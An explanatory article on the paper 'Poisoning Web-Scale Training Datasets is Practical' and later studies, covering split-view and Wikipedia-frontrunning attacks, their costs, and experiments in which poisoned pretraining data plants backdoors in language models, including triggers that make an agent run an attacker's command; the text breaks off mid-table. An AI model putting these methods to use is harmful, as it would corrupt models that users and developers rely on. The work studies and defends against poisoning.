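# "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) and its reception

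## How web-scale datasets are shared, and what the paper asked

Data poisoning means adding malicious examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an outsider could poison datasets that researchers gather from the web and share. The attacker could buy expired domains that image datasets still link to, or edit Wikipedia just before Wikimedia, the organisation that runs it, copies it for download. The authors did not poison any public dataset. The domains they bought returned an error for every image request, they did not edit Wikipedia, and they tested how poisoning affects a model by altering only their own copy of a dataset.

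Nine people wrote the paper. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Andreas Terzis and Kurt Thomas worked at Google, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, Will Pearce at the chip maker NVIDIA, and Hyrum Anderson at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. They posted a first version as a preprint in February 2023, and the work also became a talk, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), at the security conference Black Hat USA. A revised version followed in May 2024, the same month they presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic computer security conference. Some numbers can therefore differ slightly. For example, the abstract mentions 10 popular datasets, while the revised paper lists 13, because three more came out after the first version and had the same weakness.

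### Poisoning before 2023

A CLIP-type model learns to match images with text from captioned web images. To make it mistake one particular photograph of a dog for a basketball, an attacker adds several copies of the photograph to the training data, each with a caption that mentions a basketball. The model then learns to associate that photograph with the word "basketball". It still recognises other dogs, and its score on ordinary tests hardly changes, so its owner has little reason to suspect tampering.

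Researchers call this a targeted attack because it concerns one chosen input. A backdoor makes the model misbehave on any input that carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and behave normally otherwise. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) add indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model perform worse overall. They also point to cases outside the laboratory, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to pick up language from its users and picked up offensive statements.

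For more than ten years, researchers commonly assumed that an attacker could control about 1% of the training data, which would be four million images in a dataset of 400 million. Two papers from 2021 lowered that figure. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied models that receive labels for only a few images and guess the rest as they train. Because such a model learns from its own guesses, an attacker can add a series of unlabelled images that leads it, step by step, to a wrong label. When malicious images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled set, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts, averaged over experiments on three image datasets. At 0.5%, it succeeded in 91%.

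Attacking CLIP-type models takes far less poisoned data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis trained such models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. Three malicious images, or 0.0001% of the set, were enough to give a chosen photograph a chosen wrong label in 40% of trials. A backdoor took 300 images, or 0.01%, and worked about half the time. The number of malicious images seemed to matter more than their share of the set. With 300, the backdoor worked about equally well whether the training set held 50,000 images or 3 million, but with 75 it weakened once the set grew beyond a million.

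Carlini and colleagues roughly summarize this earlier work as a range of 0.001% to 0.01% of the images. The headline figures in the two 2021 papers run from 0.0001% to 0.1%, depending on the attack and the kind of model, and the success rate at the lowest figure is well under one half. The upper end of Carlini and colleagues' range, 0.01%, became the benchmark for later measurements of what an attacker could buy.

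All these experiments began with the poison already in the dataset. Carlini and Terzis remarked that anyone able to post images to the internet could carry out their attack, but a posted image enters a dataset only if somebody's crawler collects it, and nothing more is added once the dataset is finished. In slides for a talk on the 2023 work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini promised an attack "without time machines". He also complained that there were about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no real attacks, because researchers tended to study what an attack could do and seldom whether anyone could carry it out.

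*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of published attacks, had raised similar doubts. It found that the attacks' reported success often depended on particular and sometimes unrealistic choices of model and training procedure. The doubts later got some support from industry. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and concluded that poisoning research assumes the attacker can alter an impractically large share of the training data. They did not dismiss the threat, since some attacks need only a small share.

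In 2023, it was still an open question how an outsider with ordinary means could get malicious examples into a dataset that people actually use. Cinà and colleagues had reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and defences against it from the preceding 15 years, but few researchers had asked this question. Few have taken it up since. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) still found few works on poisoning the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

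### Links and snapshots

The answer that Carlini and colleagues gave depends on how people share web data, and there are two common ways.

A distributed dataset is a list of links with captions or labels. Anyone who wants the images downloads them from the original websites. One example is *LAION-400M* (2021), which lists links to 400 million images with their captions. A volunteer community built it because no public dataset was large enough to train a CLIP-type model from scratch. LAION, the non-profit behind it, describes its datasets in *Questions, answered* as "simply indexes to the internet".

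Sharing links instead of images saves storage. According to LAION's release page for the dataset, the list of links and captions takes up 50 gigabytes, while a version that includes the images, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, takes up 10 terabytes. Copyright is another reason, because most of the images belong to other people and a list of links doesn't copy them. Links also help protect privacy, because when someone removes a photograph from their own website, people who download the dataset afterwards no longer get it. The practice continues, and the project list in LAION's *Open by default* includes a video dataset with 1.3 billion links.

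A centralized dataset is stored content published by an organisation. The usual examples are Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Both change constantly, so people download a snapshot, or dated copy. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead offers snapshots, which it calls dumps. These dumps have long been widely used to train language models. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words Google used to train BERT, an influential early language model.

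Several parties stand between a web page and a trained model:

- The **maintainer** compiles and publishes the list of links for a distributed dataset.
- The **curator** makes the stored copy for a centralized dataset and controls when each page is copied.
- The **downloader** is the program that fetches the content behind the links. A free tool, img2dataset, does most of this work for large image datasets.
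- The **client** is the person or company that wants the data, usually to train a model.

A distributed dataset is a set of pairs (url<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>), where url<sub>i</sub> is a link to an image and c<sub>i</sub> is its caption. The link returned an image x<sub>i</sub> when the maintainer visited it at time t<sub>i</sub>, and it returns an image x′<sub>i</sub> to a client who visits it at a later time t′<sub>i</sub>. People treat x<sub>i</sub> and x′<sub>i</sub> as the same image, although nothing in the list guarantees that they match.

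### Two attacks

In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content behind a link after the maintainer has compiled the dataset, so clients that download it later get the new content. The attack exploits the clients' trust that the link still returns what the maintainer saw. The name refers to the maintainer's and the clients' different views of the same dataset.

One row in Carlini's slides pairs a link with the caption "a very typical bus station". Suppose the image sat on a small travel blog. The maintainer's crawler finds it, an automatic check confirms that the picture and caption fit, and the pair goes into the list. Two years later the blogger stops paying for the domain name, and it lapses. Anyone can now buy it, and an attacker does, then puts a different image at the old address. The list itself has not changed, so nobody who inspects it will notice. The next client's downloader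 follows the link and saves the attacker's image with the original caption. Clients who downloaded the dataset before the sale are unaffected.

The attacker cannot write the captions, but can buy whichever available domains have links with suitable captions. In the dog and basketball example, those are captions that mention basketballs. A site's current owner, or someone who broke into its server, could also change what a link returns without buying a lapsed domain.

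Frontrunning poisoning exploits the client's trust that a snapshot reflects a source's normal moderation. Anyone can make a malicious edit to Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo it within minutes. The attacker therefore makes the edit shortly before the page is copied, since it only needs to be live at that moment to enter the snapshot. The term comes from finance, where frontrunning means trading just ahead of a large order one knows is coming.

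Wikimedia starts a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Copying takes nearly a day, so different articles are copied at different hours. Suppose someone inserts a false claim into an article on a minor medicine a few minutes before it is copied. Ten minutes after the article is copied, a volunteer removes the claim. Almost no reader has seen it on the live site, but the dump still contains it, and so will every training set built from that dump.

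A split-view attacker needs lasting control of a web address but doesn't have to time the attack, because clients download the content over months and years. Frontrunning requires only brief control, but the attacker must accurately predict when the snapshot will be taken.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Carlini and colleagues assumed a weak attacker with no special skill, little money and no inside knowledge, since the lists of links and the progress of Wikipedia's dumps are public. Maintainers, curators and downloaders are honest and do not help the attacker. The attacker cannot alter captions or add or remove links, though in earlier experiments on CLIP-type models the attacker had supplied both the image and its caption. In a 2023 workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini called the domain attack "trivial". He and his colleagues put its cost at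 no more than $60 a year for 0.01% of a dataset's images, and estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles were vulnerable to frontrunning.

The modest assumptions strengthen the claim that the attacks are practical, since an attacker with better access could do at least as much. Split-view poisoning still works only if clients do not check that the images they receive are the ones the maintainer saw. Frontrunning works only if moderators need some time to find a malicious edit. Some delay is unavoidable on a site that anyone can edit, but clients skip the check out of habit and could use a standard tool, cryptographic hashes, to do it.

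That tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, for example, computes a 256-bit number from a file of any size. The same file always yields the same number, changing any bit yields a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given number. The maintainer can therefore compute h<sub>i</sub> = H(x<sub>i</sub>) for each image while compiling the dataset, where H is the hash function, and publish it beside the link and caption. The downloader computes H(x′<sub>i</sub>) for each file received and discards the file if the result is not h<sub>i</sub>. This check catches the bus-station swap even if the new picture looks harmless.

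Of the 13 datasets in the revised paper, only two came with cryptographic hashes of their images when the authors examined them. Both were collections of celebrity faces, from 2010 and 2014, and most of the programs that people used to download them ignored the hashes. One of LAION's later releases included hashes only of the text of each link and caption, which a split-view attacker doesn't change. COYO-700M, a Korean dataset of 747 million images, came with perceptual hashes. These stay the same when an image is resized or compressed, so an attacker can craft a different image that passes the check. Without a cryptographic hash, a client can hardly tell a poisoned image from a harmless change, because images on the web change constantly. But cryptographic hashes also reject images with harmless changes, which shrinks the dataset. This concerned maintainers when several of them added hashes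 after the authors' warning.

Hashes do nothing against frontrunning. A poisoned dump is exactly the file that Wikimedia meant to publish, and its hash will match.

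## Measurements: what an attacker could buy or edit

### Expired and buyable domains

Split-view poisoning needs domains that have lapsed and are available to buy. To find lapsed domains, Carlini and colleagues looked up every dataset's domains in the Domain Name System, the directory that translates names into network addresses. They ran the lookups from two data centres in different places, in May 2022 and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned the answer that no such name exists. This rule excludes websites with broken servers, because their names stay in the directory, and domains that had lapsed in May but were renewed by August.

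Carlini et al. counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it in August 2022. They excluded names that squatters held for resale, even when a registrar listed them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They also checked prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. Both choices lower the buyable share, so a patient attacker could probably buy somewhat more than the paper reports.

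The table gives the results for four datasets. PubFig is a collection of celebrity faces, and CC-3M is the Conceptual Captions set from the earlier poisoning experiments. The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 59,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
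| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |

Carlini and colleagues found that older datasets are easier to poison, since more of their domains have had time to lapse. PubFig fits that pattern, but COYO-700M, the newest of the four, had a larger expired share than CC-3M or LAION-400M. The researchers checked it on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, while they were writing their paper. Expired domains already hosted 0.15% of its images, and buying those domains would have cost less than $10,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, so the earliest domains had time to lapse before anyone could download the list. Downloading a dataset promptly therefore does not protect against poisoning through expired domains.

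For $1,000, an attacker gets a share of PubFig six times as large as the share of LAION-400M, but that is about 190 images in PubFig against 200,000 in LAION-400M. In the earlier backdoor experiments on CLIP-type models, the number of malicious images seemed to matter more than their share of the dataset. If that holds generally, an attacker gets more for the same money from the largest datasets.

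### The $60 estimate

To estimate the cost of an attack, Carlini et al. ranked the buyable domains by images hosted per dollar and added up prices from the top of the list. For LAION-400M, $60 was enough to buy domains hosting 0.01% of the images, which is about 40,800 images, or 680 per dollar. The price covers one year's registration, so an attacker who wants to catch later downloads has to pay again. The 2023 version used Google Domains prices from August 2022 and the 2024 version used registrar prices from July 2023, with the same result.

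A small budget can buy control of many images because a few expired domains hosted so many of them. LAION-400M draws on about 5.6 million domains, which supply an average of about 73 images each. If a domain costs $12 a year, $60 buys five, and these must have hosted an average of about 8,000 images each to reach 40,800. The remaining domains offer fewer images per dollar, so a budget of $1,000, nearly 17 times as large, buys only five times as many images.

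Carlini and his co-authors bought domains only to count downloads, but Carlini wrote in the summary of his workshop talk that these purchases gave the group control over 0.01% of each dataset. A real attacker would also have to find the domains and prepare suitable material. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that this work, together with buying the domains, would probably outweigh the benefit.

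Looking up the domains takes little work. Carlini and colleagues limited themselves to 500 lookups a second, and at that rate one pass over LAION-400M's domains takes about three hours. Matching captions to a target and making the images takes more thought. The $60 estimate leaves that work out, so it is best read as the price of access.

The table of what an attacker could buy assumes a budget of $10,000 in the 2023 version of the paper and $1,000 in the 2024 version. In the 2024 text, the share of images that a modest budget buys is still 0.02% to 0.79%, a range calculated for $10,000. The extra $9,000 would not help an attacker much. For COYO-700M, $10,000 bought 0.15% of the images on release day, and the later table gives 0.10% for $1,000, although the prices may date from different months.

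### Who still downloads the datasets

Several of the datasets were years old. A laboratory that already had a copy was safe from the attack and might never download the images again. To see whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini et al. bought six domains from each of ten datasets. They chose the three available domains that hosted the most images and three others at random. Their server recorded the time of each request, the full link and a scrambled form of the sender's network address. A notice on each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

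About 15 million requests arrived each month, or six every second. Most of this traffic could have come from search engines and other crawlers that had nothing to do with the datasets. The authors therefore counted a network address as having downloaded a dataset only if it met two conditions:

- **Recall:** the address requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on the authors' domains, including at least one from each of the six. A crawler that picks up an image here and there fails this test.
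- **Precision:** at least 50% of the address's requests to those domains were for links in the dataset. A crawler that collects everything it finds on a site is likely to fail this one.

CC-3M's six domains, for example, received 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 addresses. The precision rule alone would leave 2,007 addresses, and the recall rule alone would leave 70. Only 64 addresses pass both, fewer than 3% of the total, but they made 28,000 of the monthly requests, more than half. This is what one would expect if a small group was downloading the whole dataset and the other visitors were not.

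Two other observations support this reading. Most of the presumed downloaders requested the links in the dataset's order, which is random, so a general crawler would have no reason to follow it. And 77% of the traffic carried the browser label built into the img2dataset downloader. That label names a version of Firefox that was out of date by February 2020, so few of these requests can have come from people browsing the web.

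"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker in the researchers' place could have poisoned. The average was about 13 per dataset per month, and even the least popular datasets had at least three. The count is probably low, because the method assumes that each client uses a single address, and the logs show some clients pausing and resuming from another one. However, someone who downloaded a dataset twice would count twice, and the logs don't show whether clients used the images to train a model. The 2024 version describes the server as running for twelve months but still gives the total of 800 for "the six months", so six months is the safer period to quote.

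The billion-image datasets had fewer downloads than smaller recent ones. People rarely download them whole and instead use subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics. Clients took from a few hours to several weeks to finish downloading.

An attacker could also use lapsed domains to get text into Common Crawl. Its crawler returns to sites it has visited before, and no moderators check what it collects, so a new owner's text would enter later snapshots. Carlini et al. did not try this, and they considered the archive too large to poison as a whole. One megabyte of text would make up 2.5 billionths of it. But many training sets keep only a selected part of the archive, and the same megabyte would be a larger share of those. If it survived the filtering for CC-100, a collection of text in many languages, it would make up 0.0012% of the English portion and 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia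 and Kenya.

### Predicting when Wikipedia copies an article

Frontrunning poisoning requires no purchase, so instead of cost, Carlini et al. measured how closely an attacker could predict when a dump copies a given article and how long a bad edit usually lasts.

In 2022 the dump process followed a fixed routine. Every article has a number. The software sorted the articles by number, divided the list into blocks and gave each block to a separate worker program, which copied its articles one after another. Wikimedia published the start time and progress of each dump, and the workers kept nearly the same pace from one dump to the next. If a worker reached an article nine hours after the start of the last dump, it would therefore reach it about nine hours after the start of the next. As a formula:

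t̂<sub>i</sub> = t<sub>0</sub> + (t̂<sub>i,prev</sub> − t<sub>0,prev</sub>)

Here t<sub>0</sub> and t<sub>0,prev</sub> are the start times of the current and previous dumps, t̂<sub>i,prev</sub> is the estimated time when the previous dump copied article i, and t̂<sub>i</sub> is the predicted time for the current dump.

The previous copying time has to be estimated because the dumps do not record it. They do record the exact time of each edit, and the worker must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. For a rarely edited article, those two edits may be days apart, but a worker copies the articles in its block in order, so the limits for neighbouring articles narrow the range. Carlini et al. fitted a straight line to these limits for each block.

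The estimates for past dumps were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Projecting them onto the next dump added an error of roughly 30 minutes in most cases, partly because the dumps were getting slightly faster. With both errors, an attacker could expect to come within about an hour of the true time. The paper states elsewhere that an attacker can predict the time "down to the minute", which is more precise than its measurements support.

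### How long a bad edit lasts

Carlini et al. used the edit history of the English Wikipedia to estimate how long bad edits last, because they considered it unethical to plant false edits and time their removal. They collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and picked out those whose comments contained words for undoing an edit, such as "revert" or "rv". They assumed that each of these undid the edit immediately before it, and took the time between the two as the life of the bad edit.

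Half of the reversions came within about five minutes and 90% within a day. About 32% took longer than an hour, the relevant figure for an attacker who can only time an edit to within an hour.

### The 6.5% estimate

An edit can fail to enter the dump in two ways. The attacker may make it too late, after the worker has copied the article, or too early, so that someone reverts it before the worker arrives. Let a be the number of minutes by which the attacker shifts every edit from its predicted time. A negative value means editing earlier. The share of edits that end up in the dump is then at least

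A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ<sub>i∈D</sub> (1 − p<sub>i</sub>(a)) · (1 − L<sub>i</sub>(a))

where D is the set of articles and |D| is their number. L<sub>i</sub>(a) is 1 if the edit comes after the earliest time at which the worker could have copied article i, and 0 otherwise. p<sub>i</sub>(a) is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the latest time at which the worker could have copied the article.

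Suppose the worker copied an article between 14:00 and 14:45. An attacker who edits it at 13:45 is certainly not too late, so L is 0. The edit must last an hour, until 14:45, to be sure of entering the dump. About 32% of reversions take longer than that, so the article contributes 0.32 to the sum. Suppose the range for a second article starts at 13:30. An edit at 13:45 might still be in time, but the formula counts it as too late, so this article contributes nothing. The average over the two articles is 0.16.

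Carlini et al. tried many values of the shift a over the whole English Wikipedia, and the best one gave 6.5%. This is far below 32% because the formula makes worst-case assumptions on both counts, and because the same shift has to be used for every article. If the attacker edits early enough to be in time for most articles, many of the edits have to last for hours.

The 6.5% figure is an average chance of success, assuming the attacker edits every article once, not the share of articles that are exposed. Nobody could do this in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders, and the calculation leaves out both constraints. Carlini et al. also chose the best value of *a* with hindsight, though they expected that an attacker could find a good one from older dumps.

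Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The formula assumes that the attacker tries each article only once, but a real attacker could repeat the edit. The data also include only edits that somebody undid, so they omit false claims that no one notices, which would last indefinitely. The effect of the reversion times is less clear, because editors also revert clumsy contributions and edits they disagree with, and the comments do not reliably distinguish these from vandalism. If editors revert vandalism faster than other edits, the true success rate is lower, but a subtle falsehood might last longer than either. Carlini et al. could not settle this without planting edits.

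Carlini and colleagues compared their result, 6.5% of Wikipedia articles, with the far smaller poisoning rates that earlier attacks needed. But the poisoned share of a training set is smaller when Wikipedia is only part of it. Wikipedia supplied 1.5% of the Pile, a large collection of English text for training language models. Even if the attacker replaced the full text of each affected article, and those articles were of average length, about 0.1% of the Pile's text would be poisoned. Inserting a sentence or two into each article would poison much less.

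An attacker can sometimes achieve their goal by editing only a few articles. People can query DBpedia, a database of facts extracted automatically from Wikipedia dumps, for lists such as politicians who belonged to gangs. One well-timed edit to a biography could put an innocent person on that list, and the error might stay for months because the database is updated infrequently.

### Other languages and newer dumps

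Carlini et al. repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Some of the larger ones, such as Spanish and Italian, were close to English. The very low results for Slovak and Slovenian may not mean that those Wikipedias are safer. They had too few edits to determine the copying times precisely, and in such cases the method assumes the worst for the attacker.

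These figures are rougher than the English one. None of the authors was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, and they compiled the list of words for "revert" in each language from samples of comments. The figures still matter because models for other languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, so no other material would have diluted any poisoned article.

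All these timings describe the 2022 dump process, which Wikimedia has since begun to replace. The old process was still running in September 2025, and logs in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (2025), a bug report by the user OloffTheMeta, show that it still divided the English Wikipedia into consecutive ranges of article numbers. The *Wikimedia Downloads* page now marks those dumps as deprecated and directs users to a newer set of files. According to *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, a 2025 entry in Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, the new process starts on the 1st and 15th of each month and reads the articles from a stored table. According to another Phabricator entry, the table of current article versions is updated daily.

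An attacker would now have to predict when the last update before an export picks up an article. That could be easier or harder than predicting when a worker would reach it. The 6.5% estimate does not apply to the new files.

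## Training experiments: whether a small poisoned share changes a model

Poisoning a dataset only matters if it changes the models trained on it. The 2021 experiments on CLIP-type models left some doubt about whether this would happen with LAION-400M, because it is more than a hundred times larger than the dataset they used and a split-view attacker cannot write the captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore trained a model to test whether poisoning still works under these conditions.

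### The CLIP test

A CLIP-type model turns every image and every caption into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for a matching image and caption closer together. To label an image I, the model compares its list f(I) with the list g(k) for each possible label k and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity:

label(I) = argmax<sub>k</sub> f(I) · g(k) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(k)‖)

If an attacker pairs one picture with many captions about apples, the picture's list moves towards the list for "apple".

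The researchers tried this with ten labels from ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes. For each label, they found 1,000 images on domains that were for sale whose captions contained the word, and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture in their own copy of the dataset. They also tried to make the safety filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion block harmless pictures. The filter flags any picture that the model places close to one of a list of unsafe concepts. For each of ten harmless pictures, they took 1,000 images whose captions LAION's index marked as unsafe and replaced them with that picture.

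Training a CLIP model is expensive, so a single run contained all 20 attacks. The model used ViT-B/32, a small standard design, and trained for 32 passes through the data. It gave the attacker's label to 60% of the ten object targets, and the filter flagged about 90% of the ten harmless pictures. The 1,000 images for one target are 0.00025% of the dataset (an appendix to the 2023 version misprints this as 0.000025%), and the images for all 20 targets are 0.005%.

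This experiment shows that very rare poison can work in a dataset of 400 million images even when the attacker cannot write captions, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often. Six successes in ten targets are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and that range assumes the targets were independent, although they shared one model. Every target had 1,000 poisoned images, so the test doesn't show how few would have been enough. It also did not include a backdoor. A client who removed duplicate images before training would have deleted nearly all the poisoned copies.

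The $60 estimate ignored captions, but in this test they had to fit. The researchers allowed up to $1,000 of domains for each of the two goals, or an average of up to $100 per target. That is still cheap, but $60 would not necessarily have bought these 20,000 images.

### Language models: a share or a number?

Carlini and colleagues did no such test for Wikipedia, whose text matters mainly for language models. After pretraining, these models go through post-training, which turns them into assistants. This usually involves training on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning) and on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Companies tend to choose their post-training data carefully and keep it private, so an outsider can realistically poison only the pretraining data, and the effect has to survive post-training.

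The first to test this were Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on 100 billion tokens, or word fragments. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They tried four attacks:

- **Denial of service:** the model writes gibberish when it sees a trigger.
- **Context extraction:** a trigger makes it repeat its prompt, which may be private.
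- **Jailbreaking:** a trigger makes it comply with harmful requests.
- **Belief manipulation:** with no trigger at all, it favours one product over another or states a chosen falsehood.

Every attack except jailbreaking had a measurable effect after clean post-training, though this is a low bar because it only requires a difference from an unpoisoned model. Denial of service was the strongest attack. It made models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and the effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

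Poisoning a fixed share of a dataset also becomes harder as the dataset grows. At 0.1%, an attacker needs a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the training set. If attacks really required a fixed share, large models would be harder to poison than small ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and running each setup three times. The backdoor again made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

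The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

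The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training, so their main experiment does not show whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment, they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

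The poisoned share does matter when the harm is a general decline in the model's performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε<sup>a</sup>, where ε is the poisoned share of tokens and C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. An attacker who wants to degrade a model in general therefore still needs more poison as the dataset grows.

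Most of these language models trained on far less text than current ones do. The closest test to present practice is *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), from the French research institute Inria. The researchers gave their models harmless backdoors so that others could study them. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. One sequence of three Latin words makes them switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 samples, and the model saw each sample once. According to the paper, the triggers made up between 0.000025% and 0.00005% of all tokens.

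The smallest model switched language in about 90% of tests, and the two larger ones in 98% to 99%. Backdoors can therefore work in models trained on trillions of tokens. But 25,600 samples is about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, so the Gaperon results don't confirm that 250 would be enough at this scale.

### A backdoor that runs a command

Poisoning could do much more harm than making a model write gibberish if the model works as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make such an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, with a stage of reinforcement learning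 on command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. They ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once.

With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, it succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not reveal the backdoor.

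Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes sense for an agent that may meet the trigger many times, but the chance of success on any single try is lower. The attack worked best when the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated a conversation with the agent had a success rate of only 3.2% with the file-path trigger in the largest model.

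The 92.7% figure also came from a training set with about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of tokens), far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the rare string and the largest model, in one run per setting. The success rate was 20.0% at 0.1% of tokens, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The last two figures are too close to rank from single runs. Some effect remains at low rates, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can produce a reliable backdoor of this kind.

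### What data curation removes

In all these language-model experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training set. Text from the web first has to pass through data curation, which extracts the text of each page, filters it and removes duplicates. Graf and colleagues centred their criticism of earlier work, including that of Carlini and colleagues, on this step. They also objected that Wikipedia is a small target. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of text for training language models.

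Poisoning 6.5% of those articles would affect about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. Wikipedia is still large enough for an attack if the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share. At a 6.5% chance per edit, an attacker would have to edit about 3,800 articles to get 250 poisoned ones into a dump. Wikipedia's limits on editing make that difficult, and moderators would easily spot the long passages of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used. However, developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so its share of documents understates its influence.

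Graf and colleagues looked at a larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a malicious comment reaches a training set in three steps:

1. **Can anyone post on the page?** They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4%.
2. **Does the comment survive text extraction?** They replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short malicious ones, averaging 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9%.
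3. **Does the page pass the filters?** General rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the rest passed the quality filter. Multiplied together, that is about 5.5%.

The overall estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of pages

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) This is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Reaching that share would require an attacker to try every page in the crawl, which nobody could do, but a smaller campaign might be enough. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those have no comment section, so an attacker who chose only pages with one would have to try about 6,300.

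Both numbers are probably too low. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, and a visible comment section may still require a login or block automated posts. The target of 250 also comes from documents that were mostly poison, whereas a 37-word comment is a small part of someone else's page. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

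Graf and colleagues then trained models to see whether text of this kind has any effect. The poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table gives the results when the poison made up 0.1% of tokens. The middle columns show how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of effect that survived |
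|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
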